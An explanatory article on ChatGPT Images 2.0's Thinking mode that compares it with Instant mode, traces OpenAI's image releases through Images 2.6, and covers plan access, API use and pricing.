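# Thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0: reasoning, web search and sets of up to eight images

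## What Thinking mode is and what came before it

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image feature in its chatbot ChatGPT, on April 21, 2026, and announced it in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026). A user describes a picture in words, or uploads one and describes a change, and ChatGPT returns an image. Instant mode generates the image immediately and is open to every ChatGPT user. Thinking mode adds reasoning and lets ChatGPT search the web, produce up to eight related images from one prompt and check its own output. OpenAI's help page *Images in ChatGPT* lists this mode as "Images with thinking" and limits it to certain paid plans.

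The two modes can produce similar images when a request is self-contained. The Decoder's launch report, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*, gave both the same prompt: a realistic photograph of a monkey with a pink banana, sitting on a tiger, while behind them a horse rides an astronaut. A generator that relies on familiar pictures will put the astronaut on the horse instead. Both modes handled the prompt well, though the Instant picture looked slightly artificial and the Thinking picture looked more like a real photograph. The report published only one picture per mode, and image generators give a different result each time, so another run could have shown no difference or favored Instant. The prompt also needed nothing from the web and asked for a single image, so it did not test most of what Thinking adds.

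The difference between Instant and Thinking is clearer when someone wants a comic in several pages or a poster about this week's news. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) lists web search and multi-image generation as features of Thinking. Instant lacks both. Thinking can also be slow. Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026), based on a day with the new feature, advised readers to plan ahead because the added reasoning meant that images could take quite a while.

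### The model that draws and the model that reasons

An image model is a neural network that turns a written prompt, sometimes with pictures attached, into a new picture. What it can depict depends on its training data, which end at a date called the knowledge cutoff. The picture it produces fits the prompt but is not necessarily true. For example, in *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison had several models draw crowded scenes in the style of the *Where's Waldo?* books, with a raccoon holding a ham radio somewhere in the crowd. Willison could not find a raccoon in some of them. When someone else asked ChatGPT to draw a red circle around the raccoon in one of those pictures, it added both the circle and a raccoon that was not in the original.

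A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. It works in text, where it can compare options, identify missing facts or write out a plan. It needs tools to do anything beyond writing. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the conversation for the model to use. Search engines and image models can both serve as tools.

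OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, describes this arrangement. Image generation is a built-in tool that OpenAI's general-purpose language models ("mainline models") can call during a conversation or a longer task. The mainline model, for example gpt-5.5, automatically revises the user's prompt when it calls the tool, and developers can read the new wording in the `revised_prompt` field. Developers can also bypass the language model by using the Image API, which sends requests directly to the image model. OpenAI recommends this API for generating a single image from a single prompt.

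On launch day, Willison used gpt-image-2, the image model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, directly, with no reasoning model in between. The first picture apparently lacked the requested raccoon. Willison then raised the quality setting to high and the size to 3840 by 2160 pixels, and the raccoon appeared at the bottom left. That picture cost about 40 cents. Willison concluded that OpenAI had taken the lead from Google, at least for the moment. Since gpt-image-2 was a strong image model by itself, a good picture made in Thinking mode doesn't prove that the thinking made it good.

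The developer guide covers OpenAI's programming interface, but it is fairly safe to infer that ChatGPT also uses a language model for the reasoning and a separate image model for the drawing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests, says that Thinking mode "adds reasoning and tool use to the image generation process". Users also reach the mode by choosing a language model. According to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*, web search and multiple images become available when the user selects a thinking or Pro model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch post is less accurate. As quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think*, it calls Images 2.0 "our first image model with thinking capabilities", which implies that the image model itself does the reasoning.

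Much of what OpenAI advertised in April therefore has little to do with Thinking. The gpt-image-2 model itself renders Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali text better, gives finer control of small details and supports formats from 3:1 to 1:3. The Decoder noted that all ChatGPT users get the gains in image quality, whichever mode they use.

### From GPT-4o to Images 2.0

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI released an image generator built into GPT-4o, a language model already used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) said the company had trained its models on online images and text together, so that the generator could draw on GPT-4o's general knowledge and on whatever the user had already said or uploaded in the chat. OpenAI claimed that the generator could handle 10 to 20 different objects in a scene, while other systems struggled with five to eight. An image often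 took up to a minute to generate. The release also involved a reasoning model, but OpenAI used it for safety, to find ambiguities in its content policies and help moderate prompts and images. OpenAI made the technology available to developers in April 2025 as gpt-image-1.

The next version, Images 1.5, came out on December 16, 2025. In *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), OpenAI promised generation up to four times faster, edits that change only what the user asks for, and denser and smaller text. One demonstration asked for a six-by-six grid with a named item in every cell and compared the result with the older model's attempt. OpenAI did not announce any reasoning or web search before drawing. Users did not need to select anything, because the image model worked with every language model in ChatGPT. OpenAI conceded that "results remain imperfect".

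Users could already ask ChatGPT to do research before making an image, as Willison (2025) did in *The new ChatGPT Images is here* on the day of that release. Willison requested an infographic about Datasette, an open-source data tool, then told ChatGPT to run extensive searches, gather relevant information and try again. Thinking mode later took over roughly this routine, but here a person had to request each step. The resulting infographic was usable but still had broken words in its small print, such as "inc uding chaps". Searching can supply a caption's content but can't fix its lettering, which depends on the image model.

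By that time Google was selling something very close to Thinking mode. It released the image model Nano Banana Pro in November 2025. *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* says that Google built it on the language model Gemini 3 Pro and used that model's reasoning to produce more accurate pictures. It could also connect to Google Search, and one of Google's examples was a pop-art infographic of the current weather. Fortin and Raisinghani of Google DeepMind, writing for developers in *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*, describe the search function as an option that retrieves web data according to the user's prompt. Google even used the same label, since users of the Gemini app reached Nano Banana Pro by choosing "Create images" with the "Thinking" model.

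OpenAI's "first" therefore means first among its own models, as the word "our" in the launch post shows. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) kept that qualification. *A new top banana* (Toback, 2026), a post on a Duke University site, dropped it, presenting Thinking as the biggest difference from rival models and classing the whole Nano Banana series as high-speed "pattern matchers". Google's announcement contradicts that description for Nano Banana Pro, at least. The Decoder was more accurate in writing that Images 2.0 shares its core capability with Nano Banana Pro.

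The image sets are more likely to be new. Google said Nano Banana Pro could combine up to 14 input images and preserve the resemblance of up to five people, but it did not mention generating a series of separate pictures from one prompt in either of its two posts. Its storyboard example has all the shots on a single sheet.

TechRadar's *'Not just generating images. It’s thinking'* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying at the April launch that Images 2.0 was "like going from GPT-3 to GPT-5 all at once". Willison, who also followed the livestream, understood him to be comparing gpt-image-1 with gpt-image-2. On that reading, Altman was not describing what the reasoning contributes.

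### What the mode was meant to fix

An image model without a search tool cannot show what happened after its knowledge cutoff unless the user supplies the facts. Web search can supply them, but it may not find the right material. When Axios asked for a mock newspaper based on its latest headlines, the first version used old articles. The second had the current stories but looked more like a mock-up than a finished newspaper.

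Earlier tools also struggled with dense layouts. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just launched Images 2.0, and it finally fixes warped text* lists warped text, poor layouts and vague prompt-following as their usual flaws. A short prompt for a poster with a dozen captions leaves the image model to decide their wording, order and position. TechRadar says the reasoning step breaks the request into parts and settles how they fit together before the drawing starts. This should help more with deciding what goes where than with geometry. eWeek reports that OpenAI admits the model can still fail on origami instructions, Rubik's Cubes and hidden or angled surfaces, and that a person may need to check the arrows and labels in diagrams.

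Someone who wanted an illustrated story also had to prompt for each image separately, and a character's face, coat or markings could change from one image to the next. In its launch post, OpenAI offered a coherent set of up to eight images "with character and object continuity". In a preview for Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*, the reporter got a four-page manga about a pet cat from one request. But when the same reporter asked ChatGPT to turn an earlier drawing of a cat into a file with a transparent background, the cat came back slightly altered. That was an edit rather than a set, so it doesn't count directly against the eight-image feature, but the underlying problem is the same.

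OpenAI kept working on this. In September 2026, Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) still described keeping people and pets recognisable as something image generators had struggled with, but found the new version, Images 2.5, much better at it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) made fidelity to the people and things in reference photos one of the version's main selling points. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) again promised consistent characters and products across edits.

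### The kinds of evidence

OpenAI's documents are the best source for what the company says Thinking mode does and who may use it, but they cannot settle how well it works. Its demonstrations prove that a given result is possible, but they don't show how many attempts came before it. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of reasoning because researchers run the same requests with and without it. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026) found that written reasoning before drawing raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image from 59.1 to 66.5 out of 100. Gemini is a different system from OpenAI's, however, and the same study found no significant gain for another pipeline, built on Qwen-Image-Edit. Blind votes, in which people choose between two pictures without knowing which model made which, measure preference on a large scale, but they seldom reveal why one picture won, and an attractive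 poster with a wrong date can win. Hands-on trials by journalists and users turn up failures that a company would leave out of a demonstration, but they usually rely on a handful of prompts that nobody repeated. OpenAI's safety test directly compared Instant and Thinking on the same 3,112 prompts, with published numbers, but it counted images that break OpenAI's content policy and how many of those the filters catch, so it doesn't show whether Thinking draws better pictures.

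## How a request runs in Instant and in Thinking, by OpenAI's account

OpenAI has not published a full account of how either mode turns a prompt into a picture. The closest sources are a short entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and a few sentences in the system card. The developer guide has more detail, but only about the programming interface (API). Journalists added a little from the launch post and a press briefing. The rest is inferred from how ChatGPT and its tools normally work.

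Suppose a member of a running club uploads the club's logo and a PDF with the start times, and asks ChatGPT for a poster for Saturday's race that includes the weather forecast. To make the poster, ChatGPT would have to reuse the logo, read the PDF and look up the forecast on the web.

### The poster in Instant mode

According to OpenAI's system card, safety classifiers evaluate requests before they reach the image model, and ChatGPT refuses any that break policy.

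A language model then probably writes the prompt for the image model, as it does in the API. For ChatGPT this is an inference, but the system card supports it by referring to text and images "provided to the image generation tool". In April, ChatGPT's Instant option used the language model GPT-5.3 Instant, so a language model very likely takes part in Instant mode too, but without reasoning at length first.

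The logo can go straight to gpt-image-2, but the PDF can't. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2*, the model's page for developers, lists only text and images as inputs. So the start times will reach the poster only if the language model reads the PDF and copies them into the prompt. This should work, since ChatGPT can answer questions about uploaded documents, but OpenAI does not describe this step for image requests.

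A second safety system checks the text and images going into the tool before drawing starts, then checks the finished picture and blocks it if it violates policy. OpenAI calls this system a "safety reasoning model" and uses it in both modes, so even an Instant image involves some reasoning, but only about whether the picture is allowed. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that this check would notice a wrong start time.

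Instant can't search the web when it makes images, so the poster will have no forecast, or an invented one, unless the member types it in. But the language model in Instant can search the web for ordinary text answers, and OpenAI advertised better search results when it released GPT-5.3 Instant in March. The member could ask for Saturday's forecast first and request the poster in the next message. In this routine, much like Willison's in December 2025, a person decides when to search.

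ChatGPT has a setting that switches automatically from Instant to Thinking when a request seems to need it. OpenAI does not say whether an image request can trigger the switch. If it can, some paying users who left the selector on Instant may have received Thinking images without choosing them. Turning the setting off would avoid this problem when comparing the two modes.

### The poster in Thinking mode

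The member now selects a Thinking or Pro model and sends the same request, and the same safety checks apply. The Decoder reports that the amount of reasoning varies with the selected mode. ChatGPT's model selector offered four levels of thinking (Light, Standard, Extended and Heavy) until June 2026, when OpenAI removed Light and renamed the others Medium, High and Extra High. OpenAI has not explained what a higher level changes in a picture.

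The reasoning model starts by interpreting the request. OpenAI documents this only in general terms, writing in the system card that its reasoning technology can "turn a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". For the poster, interpretation would mean working out that runners need the date, the meeting point and the start times, even though the member did not list them. (At this stage the model may also turn a harmful request into a safe one.)

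The claim that Thinking reads the PDF is also an inference, but a safer one than for Instant. The Thinking option used GPT-5.4 Thinking at launch, which OpenAI had promoted in March for professional tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations and documents.

Web search comes next, if the model uses it. According to OpenAI's system card, Thinking can use live web data. Heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* says the model brings in current information "as needed", and Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Images 2.0* likewise says it can access the web if necessary. Presumably the reasoning model decides when to search, as a language model does for text answers. A request for Saturday's forecast should prompt a search, since no training data could contain the answer.

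The model then plans the picture, which is the best-documented step. According to the release notes, Thinking "can plan and refine image outputs before generating them", but OpenAI doesn't say what a plan contains. eWeek mentions layouts, and heise online says that the model structures the task. For the poster, a plan might fix the exact wording, put the start times in order and reserve a corner for the logo. With text tasks, GPT-5.4 Thinking can show its plan early so that the user can redirect it as it works. OpenAI has not said whether users can do this with images.

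After planning, the reasoning model calls gpt-image-2. The evidence for this is the same as in Instant. If the member had asked for a set, such as a poster, a banner and a social media graphic, Thinking could have returned up to eight images. OpenAI said in its launch post, as PetaPixel quotes it, that these "sequentially build on one another". That could mean that ChatGPT makes one image at a time and gives the earlier ones to the image model as references, or just that the images tell a story in order. Developers can use a simpler option in the API, the `n` parameter, to get several images from one request, but OpenAI does not promise in its guide that those images will share characters or objects.

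The last two steps are checking and revising. MacRumors reports that Images 2.0 can "double-check its output", but the release notes don't clearly confirm this. They describe refining outputs *before* generating them, which sounds more like improving the plan than inspecting a finished picture. The only check OpenAI describes in detail is for policy violations.

The claim that Thinking mode revises its own images is mostly an inference. In the API, the language model can call the image tool either to create a new image or to edit one already in the conversation, so it could detect a misspelled street name on the poster and call the tool again. That would fit users' reports of images being replaced by retries. But a picture that changes on the screen isn't proof of a revision, because OpenAI's API can also display up to three unfinished versions of an image while the image model is still working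 on it.

### The two modes side by side

| | Instant | Thinking | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before drawing | No extended reasoning | Plans and refines first, at several levels of effort | OpenAI's release notes |
| Web search | None for images; the user can supply facts | Yes, when needed | OpenAI's system card; "when needed" from the press |
| Images per prompt | One | Up to eight, meant to match | OpenAI's launch post; press |
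| Checking its own work | Policy check only, as far as OpenAI has said | Policy check, plus a "double-check" of the output | OpenAI's system card; the double-check from MacRumors |
| Waiting time | Shorter | Longer | Press; OpenAI gives no figures by mode |

OpenAI warns on its help page that an image may take a few minutes, depending on the complexity of the request, but doesn't give separate times for Instant and Thinking. In September it said that Images 2.5 had cut generation time by up to 50%, and in November it called Images 2.6 another 50% faster. If both figures held in full, generation would take a quarter as long as in April if "50% faster" means half the time, or a third as long if it means one and a half times the speed.

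Thinking mode may have gained less, because both figures describe image generation and a Thinking request also spends time on reasoning and searching. Suppose the poster took 60 seconds to research and plan and 40 seconds to draw. Halving the drawing time would only reduce the total from 100 seconds to 80.

### What the December 2025 cutoff means

Images 2.0 has a knowledge cutoff of December 2025, about four months before its release. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Launched With Native Thinking, Multiple Output Capabilities, & More* describes the model's knowledge as an "integrated general knowledge dataset" that lets it fill gaps in a prompt. If a user asks for an infographic on how to make a dish, for example, the model can supply ingredients that the user did not list. "Dataset" is a little misleading, as it suggests that the model looks things up. The model learned patterns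 from its training data and can reproduce them wrongly, so the ingredients may be wrong.

In Instant mode, the image model has only this built-in knowledge and what the user provides. That can be enough to identify an event the user doesn't name. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, written for a later version, gives the example of a prompt for a realistic outdoor crowd in Bethel, New York, on August 16, 1969. The model has to infer from the place and date that this is Woodstock. It doesn't need to search because the festival is famous and took place decades ago. OpenAI still advises users to check the clothing, staging and surroundings for historical accuracy.

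Instant's training data does not cover events after its cutoff, such as the running club moving its finish line in March 2026. Instant may also do poorly with events from the last weeks before the cutoff, because the data would include only the first reports of them. OpenAI did not give a new cutoff when it announced Images 2.5, though it promised more accurate content in images that include real-world information.

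Thinking can search the web for facts from after the knowledge cutoff, but the image must still show them correctly. If a weather site gives a high of 24°C for Saturday, the reasoning model must find the right page, pick the right day and write "24°C" into the prompt. Then gpt-image-2 must draw those characters legibly next to the right day. It could draw "42°C" even if the search found the correct temperature.

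Even a small error rate matters when an image contains a lot of text. ImagineArt's *ChatGPT Image 2*, a page from a company that offers the model, advertises text accuracy of more than 99% without explaining the measurement. If that means 99 words in 100 are correct, and errors are independent, an infographic with 100 words would be free of errors only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). That accuracy is still impressive, but a user would have to proofread every infographic.

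Even when the prompt is correct, the image model may also add facts that nobody supplied. In its prompting guide, OpenAI includes a business slide with fictional market figures and tells users to check each number "and any extra percentage the model adds". Web search doesn't prevent this, because the model adds the extra number after the search is over.

Search also helps less with a building's appearance than with a temperature or a street name, because words can't fully convey what a building looks like. If the race finishes at a bridge that opened in 2026, the reasoning model could find an article about it and describe the bridge in words, but gpt-image-2 would still draw a somewhat different bridge. The image model accepts pictures as input, so ChatGPT could in principle give it a photograph from the web, but OpenAI has not said whether Thinking does this. A user who cares about the bridge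 can upload a photograph, which would help much more than a description.

### Improvements that both modes share

Both modes use gpt-image-2, so both get its better lettering and wider range of formats. An OpenAI representative told Thurrott that the model was also significantly better than earlier versions at following detailed instructions and placing objects accurately.

ImagineArt's page does not clearly distinguish gpt-image-2 from Thinking. The company advertises near-perfect text and claims that the model "actively thinks before generating", as if Thinking's research and planning went into every picture.

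MacRumors and Neowin report that Images 2.0 can produce images at up to 2K, or roughly 2,000 pixels across. In the launch post, as quoted by PetaPixel, OpenAI wrote "up to 2K resolution in the API", which applies to developers and doesn't specify what size ChatGPT users get in either mode. According to The Decoder, sizes above 2K were still in beta at launch and could give inconsistent results.

According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT users can generate images in "any aspect ratio". The prompting guide for Images 2.6 still lists limits of 3:1 and 1:3 for developers, so the help page is probably loosely worded.

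Thinking could still improve text indirectly. The prompting guide recommends putting the required wording in quotation marks, stating where it goes and spelling unusual names letter by letter. Few people write prompts like that, but a reasoning model could do it for them, which would give the image model more exact instructions. This is a plausible inference, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of text accuracy in Instant and Thinking.

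### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The biggest gap in OpenAI's account is how the reasoning model's plan reaches the image model. If ChatGPT sends a revised text prompt, as the API does, the whole plan must be put into words, and "logo in the top left corner" is less exact than a sketch or coordinates. OpenAI may have a richer connection between the two models, but it has not described one.

It is also unclear how much planning the image model does by itself. For Images 2.6, developers can adjust this with a `complexity` setting, which OpenAI says controls "how much the image model plans before rendering". It has three levels and defaults to high. A separate `quality` setting controls how much visual detail the model can render. If the layout is right but small text is hard to read, OpenAI advises developers to keep complexity the same and compare quality settings. Planning and lettering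 are therefore at least partly separate problems, even inside the image model.

OpenAI illustrates the setting with a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating a championship. At low complexity, the trophy has a crown on it and a large banner stands in front of the team. At medium, the trophy has a laurel wreath and the shirts have crests, but the banner is still in front. At high, the banner moves into the stands, leaving the players in the foreground. The last composition sounds better, but OpenAI generated only one image at each level, so chance could explain some or all of the differences. OpenAI also says that more planning can introduce unwanted changes and may make little visible difference when the prompt already fixes the layout, text and style.

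This makes it less clear that the reasoning model does all the planning and the image model only draws. OpenAI hasn't said whether gpt-image-2, the April model, did any planning of this kind. If it did, Instant users were getting some planning too, and the two modes differed less than their names suggest. OpenAI also hasn't said which complexity level ChatGPT uses now.

OpenAI also hasn't disclosed what triggers a web search. Saturday's forecast obviously requires one, but many requests are less clear. A poster about "our new mayor" needs a search if the election was last month, but perhaps not if it was in 2023. A reasoning model may be overconfident in a wrong answer and not search, and the resulting poster would look just as polished. Asking for a search explicitly seems sensible when a date or name matters.

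OpenAI has not explained what ChatGPT compares the picture with when it double-checks. It could be the user's prompt, the model's own plan or the web pages it found, and each comparison would catch different mistakes. If the reasoning model misread the schedule and planned a 9:00 start instead of 9:30, checking the poster against the plan would not reveal the error. Only checking it against the PDF would. OpenAI also has not said how many times ChatGPT will retry or whether it warns the user when a problem remains.

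### Claims about "O-series" reasoning and autoregressive generation

Some articles are more specific than OpenAI about the technology. The Vietnamese site index.vn and a page at diyhaven858.wasmer.app, apparently a repost of a launch-day news report, both say that Thinking brings reasoning from OpenAI's "O-series" into image creation. The O-series is an earlier family of OpenAI reasoning models that includes o3. The two texts probably count as one source, because they describe in nearly the same words how the system works out an image's structure before drawing the first pixel, and both then turn to the same press briefing by Adele Li, who leads the ChatGPT Images product team. Neither presents the O-series claim as a quotation from Li.

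OpenAI itself refers to "reasoning models" and a "reasoning stack". In April 2026 the Thinking option in ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. By late May o3 was available only to paying users who turned it on in their settings, and OpenAI had scheduled its retirement for August. The claim that o3 or another O-series model plans the images is therefore probably wrong. Thinking probably does use the general approach that the O-series introduced, but little can be inferred about the design from that.

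The claim about autoregressive generation is even less well supported. An autoregressive image model builds a picture as a sequence of small pieces called tokens, each depending on the ones before it, much as a language model produces text. The main alternative, diffusion, gradually turns random noise into a picture. BestHub's *OpenAI Images 2.0 Deep Dive* calls gpt-image-2 an "autoregressive transformer" but gives no source. BestHub is also unreliable on easily checked facts. It estimates the price of a low-quality square image at $0.05, while The Decoder, citing OpenAI's price list, gives $0.006.

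OpenAI's prices suggest, but don't prove, that the model builds pictures from tokens. The company charges $30 per million tokens of image output. At the prices The Decoder lists, that comes to about 200 tokens for a low-quality square image and about 7,000 for a high-quality one. However, a company can bill in tokens for any kind of model.

ImagineArt claims, also without a source, that gpt-image-2 is "built on GPT-5.4". GPT-5.4 was the reasoning model available in ChatGPT when Images 2.0 came out, so ImagineArt may have confused the model that plans the picture with the model that draws it.

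## Who can use Thinking mode, and what changed by December 2026

Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Business plans can use Thinking mode. OpenAI's statements conflict on whether three other paid plans include it: Enterprise (for large organizations), Edu (for universities) and Go (for individuals, with fewer features than Plus).

### Access by plan

OpenAI gave two different answers in April. In its launch post on X, the company named Plus, Pro and Business and said Enterprise would follow "soon". In its release notes, OpenAI offered the mode to all paid plans, which would include Enterprise, Edu and Go. Some news reports also listed Enterprise as having access from the first day. MacRumors wrote that Images 2.0 was available to all ChatGPT, Codex and API users, which is right for the image feature as a whole but not for Thinking. (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.)

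The narrower list is probably correct for April. A user who asked about the enterprise tier under *Introducing gpt-image-2*, OpenAI's announcement on its developer forum, was told that it was "coming to Enterprise and Edu soon". Chatly's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), a vendor's blog post, also listed Plus, Pro and Business, with Enterprise to follow.

It is unclear whether Enterprise and Edu customers got access later. On September 9, OpenAI's help page still listed only Plus, Pro and Business, with Enterprise and Edu to come "soon". The wording was the same on October 27, more than six months after the launch. OpenAI may still have been withholding the mode from Enterprise and Edu customers, or it may have given them access without updating the page. It did update other parts of the page in September to describe Images 2.5, but it may not have checked the list of plans. The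 October version also predates Images 2.6, so it can't show whether access changed in November. Enterprise and Edu users can ask their workspace's administrator whether they have access.

The Go plan probably does not include Thinking mode. The only evidence that it does is the phrase "all paid plans", which OpenAI may have written without thinking of Go. OpenAI does not name Go on the help page, which is newer and more specific. It also tends to treat Go like the free plan when it assigns models. In October, for example, it gave Free and Go users a different version of GPT-6 from the one Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users received.

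| Plan | Thinking mode for images | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No, as far as OpenAI has said | Absent from every list of plans |
| Go | Probably not | Absent from the help page; "all paid plans" in the April release notes points the other way |
| Plus, Pro, Business | Yes | Help page, September and October |
| Enterprise, Edu | Unclear | "Soon" on the help page since at least September; "all paid plans" in the April release notes |

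Pro now comes in three versions, at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The more expensive ones mainly allow more use of Codex and ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks. OpenAI mentions no difference in how they make images. Chatly's post describes an extra "ImageGen Pro" for Pro subscribers, meant for the most complex pictures. This probably just means selecting the Pro model before asking for an image, since OpenAI's help page does not list it as a separate feature.

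### Selecting the mode in ChatGPT

At launch, users turned on Thinking mode by selecting a Thinking or Pro model and then asking for an image. OpenAI has since changed the model picker several times for ChatGPT in general, and it rarely mentions images in its notes on those changes.

On April 28, a week after the launch, OpenAI put controls for reasoning effort in the model picker, making it easier to ask for more or less thinking.

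On August 14, OpenAI introduced a "Think" option for Free and Go users on the web, describing it as a way to have ChatGPT "reason through a harder question". The option does not appear to give those users images with thinking, although paying users reach that mode in much the same way. The announcement doesn't mention images, and OpenAI still limited images with thinking to Plus, Pro and Business on its help page in September and October. A free user who selects "Think" and asks for a poster may therefore get a reasoned answer to the text part of the request and an ordinary Instant picture.

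On September 14, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users worldwide, who now have to choose a reasoning option themselves. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety purposes. The note does not cover Business, so Business users comparing the two modes will need to check whether their workspace still switches automatically.

GPT-6 followed on October 7. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got GPT-6 Sol, with options running from Instant up to Extra High reasoning. A Pro option above these uses the larger GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna. Users can therefore no longer rely on the word "Thinking" to tell them which option to choose. On the eligible plans, any option above Instant should presumably turn the mode on, but OpenAI has not published a table matching the new options to image features.

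The October update may also have changed what some people get when they ask for a diagram. GPT-6 can build diagrams, calculators and other interactive elements into its answers and choose the format automatically. Someone who wants a picture from the image model should probably ask for an image explicitly.

These updates also replaced the model that does the reasoning. Thinking mode ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking in April, and by October users reached GPT-6 Sol through the same menu. A test from the launch week therefore used an older image model and an older reasoning model than subscribers have now. If a new test gives better results, it will be hard to tell which of the two changes caused the improvement.

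### Images 2.5

OpenAI released Images 2.5 on September 8 to ChatGPT users on every plan. It promised more natural lighting, richer textures, better likenesses from reference photos and faster generation. It particularly emphasized editing, saying the model would change only what the user asked for and keep earlier changes intact over a long series of edits without degrading the picture.

The release also gave users more ways to explain what they want. With Sketch, they can draw a rough layout in the ChatGPT mobile app and have the model turn it into a finished picture. They can place comments on an image to request a change in one spot. Templates for posters, logos and other common formats prompt users for the details, sometimes with follow-up questions. Some users can play Snake while they wait.

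Some of these features help with problems that Thinking mode was also meant to solve. For example, a sketch of a room shows where the furniture goes more exactly than a written plan could, and a template can prompt the user for a detail that a reasoning model would otherwise have to guess. In both cases the user does part of the planning. OpenAI does not restrict either feature to subscriptions that include Thinking, so they somewhat narrow the gap between free users and those with Thinking.

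A week earlier, on August 31, OpenAI had also begun letting all ChatGPT users on mobile turn an idea or a photo into a pack of stickers, a limited kind of image set. OpenAI does not say whether ChatGPT draws the stickers separately or cuts them from one large picture, so the technique may differ from the one Thinking mode uses for sets of up to eight images.

The September announcement does not mention Thinking, web search or the limit of eight images. Its closest references are a promise of more accurate content in images that include real-world information, and a remark to developers about making "a series of on-brand creative assets". OpenAI had not dropped the mode, because "Images with thinking" stayed on the help page, but the page does not explain what the mode does or give a number of images. The evidence for the limit of eight is therefore what OpenAI said in April. The September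 release also left image generation quotas unchanged.

It is also unclear which image model ChatGPT now uses. Developers got two versions of 2.5. Flare is faster and is OpenAI's default choice for most applications, while Sunburst takes longer and offers tighter control over edits. A user replying to OpenAI's developer forum announcement, *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, wrote that ChatGPT normally uses Flare and switches to Sunburst for complex prompts. The user gave no source, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. If it is true, some of the apparent benefit of reasoning on difficult requests could come from a better image model.

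Another user in that discussion, a Pro subscriber, asked Codex to use Images 2.5 and got files labeled version 2.0. Codex may still have been using the April model, or OpenAI may not have updated the label.

### Images 2.6

Images 2.6 came out on November 4 in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Its most visible addition is GIFs, such as a short loop of a mascot waving or a product turning. OpenAI also promised more precise edits and a further increase in speed. In the API, the 2.6 version of Flare can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds, not counting any research or planning by a reasoning model.

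New controls let developers mark the part of a picture they want to change and request SVG files, according to TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026), a software directory's summary of OpenAI's documentation. SVG files store an image as shapes rather than pixels, so they stay sharp at any size. The same release added the `complexity` setting for planning.

Use of the image models grew between the two releases. OpenAI counted more than 3 billion images a week in September and 4 billion in November, across ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Both figures cover all image generation, so they don't show how popular Thinking mode is.

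### What developers get through the API

OpenAI does not sell Thinking mode to developers as a ready-made product. The Image API includes the image model but not web search or a separate reasoning model.

OpenAI's forum announcement of gpt-image-2 is good evidence that Thinking mode's extra abilities come from the reasoning model. The entry for Thinking mode begins "With reasoning models", and OpenAI then says that these can research, transform inputs, generate variations and "self-check", which confirms the self-checking that MacRumors reported. The announcement could give a different impression because it lists Thinking mode among the new features of a model "available today in the API and Codex".

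To build something similar, a developer needs the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for conversations and tasks with several steps. It lets a language model such as gpt-6-astra use the image tool, and OpenAI says the model can decide when and how to generate images. If the developer also gives it web search, the model could make the running club's poster much as ChatGPT does. The developer would still have to write instructions for checking the result and keeping a set of images consistent.

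Even then, the result might not match ChatGPT's. One forum user noted that web search in ChatGPT can return pictures, but doubted that the API's search tool passes them to the model. If the user is right, a developer who wants an accurate picture of a new bridge would have to find a photograph some other way and supply it.

Images 2.6 may not fit this arrangement. TrustList reports that the new Sunburst model works only through the Image API, citing OpenAI's model page, which marks the Responses API as unsupported. If so, developers who want reasoning and drawing in one request would have to use the 2.5 models. But TrustList may have misread the page. In the Responses API, a language model always runs the conversation and uses the image model as a tool, so the mark could just mean that Sunburst can't replace the language model. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* explicitly says that developers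 can select Flare in the Image API or as the model behind the Responses API's image tool.

Codex is a third option, and it comes with a ChatGPT subscription. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) noted at launch that designers could make interface mockups there, in the same workspace they use for code. At first, forum users who connected their own software to a Codex plan had to send image requests through a language model. By September, one reported calling the 2.5 image models directly.

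### Prices

ChatGPT subscribers pay nothing extra per image within their plan's limits. Developers pay OpenAI $5 per million tokens of text input, $8 per million of image input and $30 per million of image output. These rates have not changed since April, and TrustList gives the same rates for both 2.6 models. Input that OpenAI has already processed and stored costs a quarter as much, but for gpt-image-2 and the 2.5 models this discount applies only to images made through the Responses API.

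At the launch prices for gpt-image-2, eight square images would cost about 5 cents at low quality and $1.70 at high quality, not counting the input. Images 2.5 has five quality levels instead of three, and a forum user who tried OpenAI's price calculator found that the five cover the same range of token counts as the old three. The top level is now "max", so a developer who switches models and leaves the setting on "high" will probably pay less per image, but may also get less detail than the model can produce.

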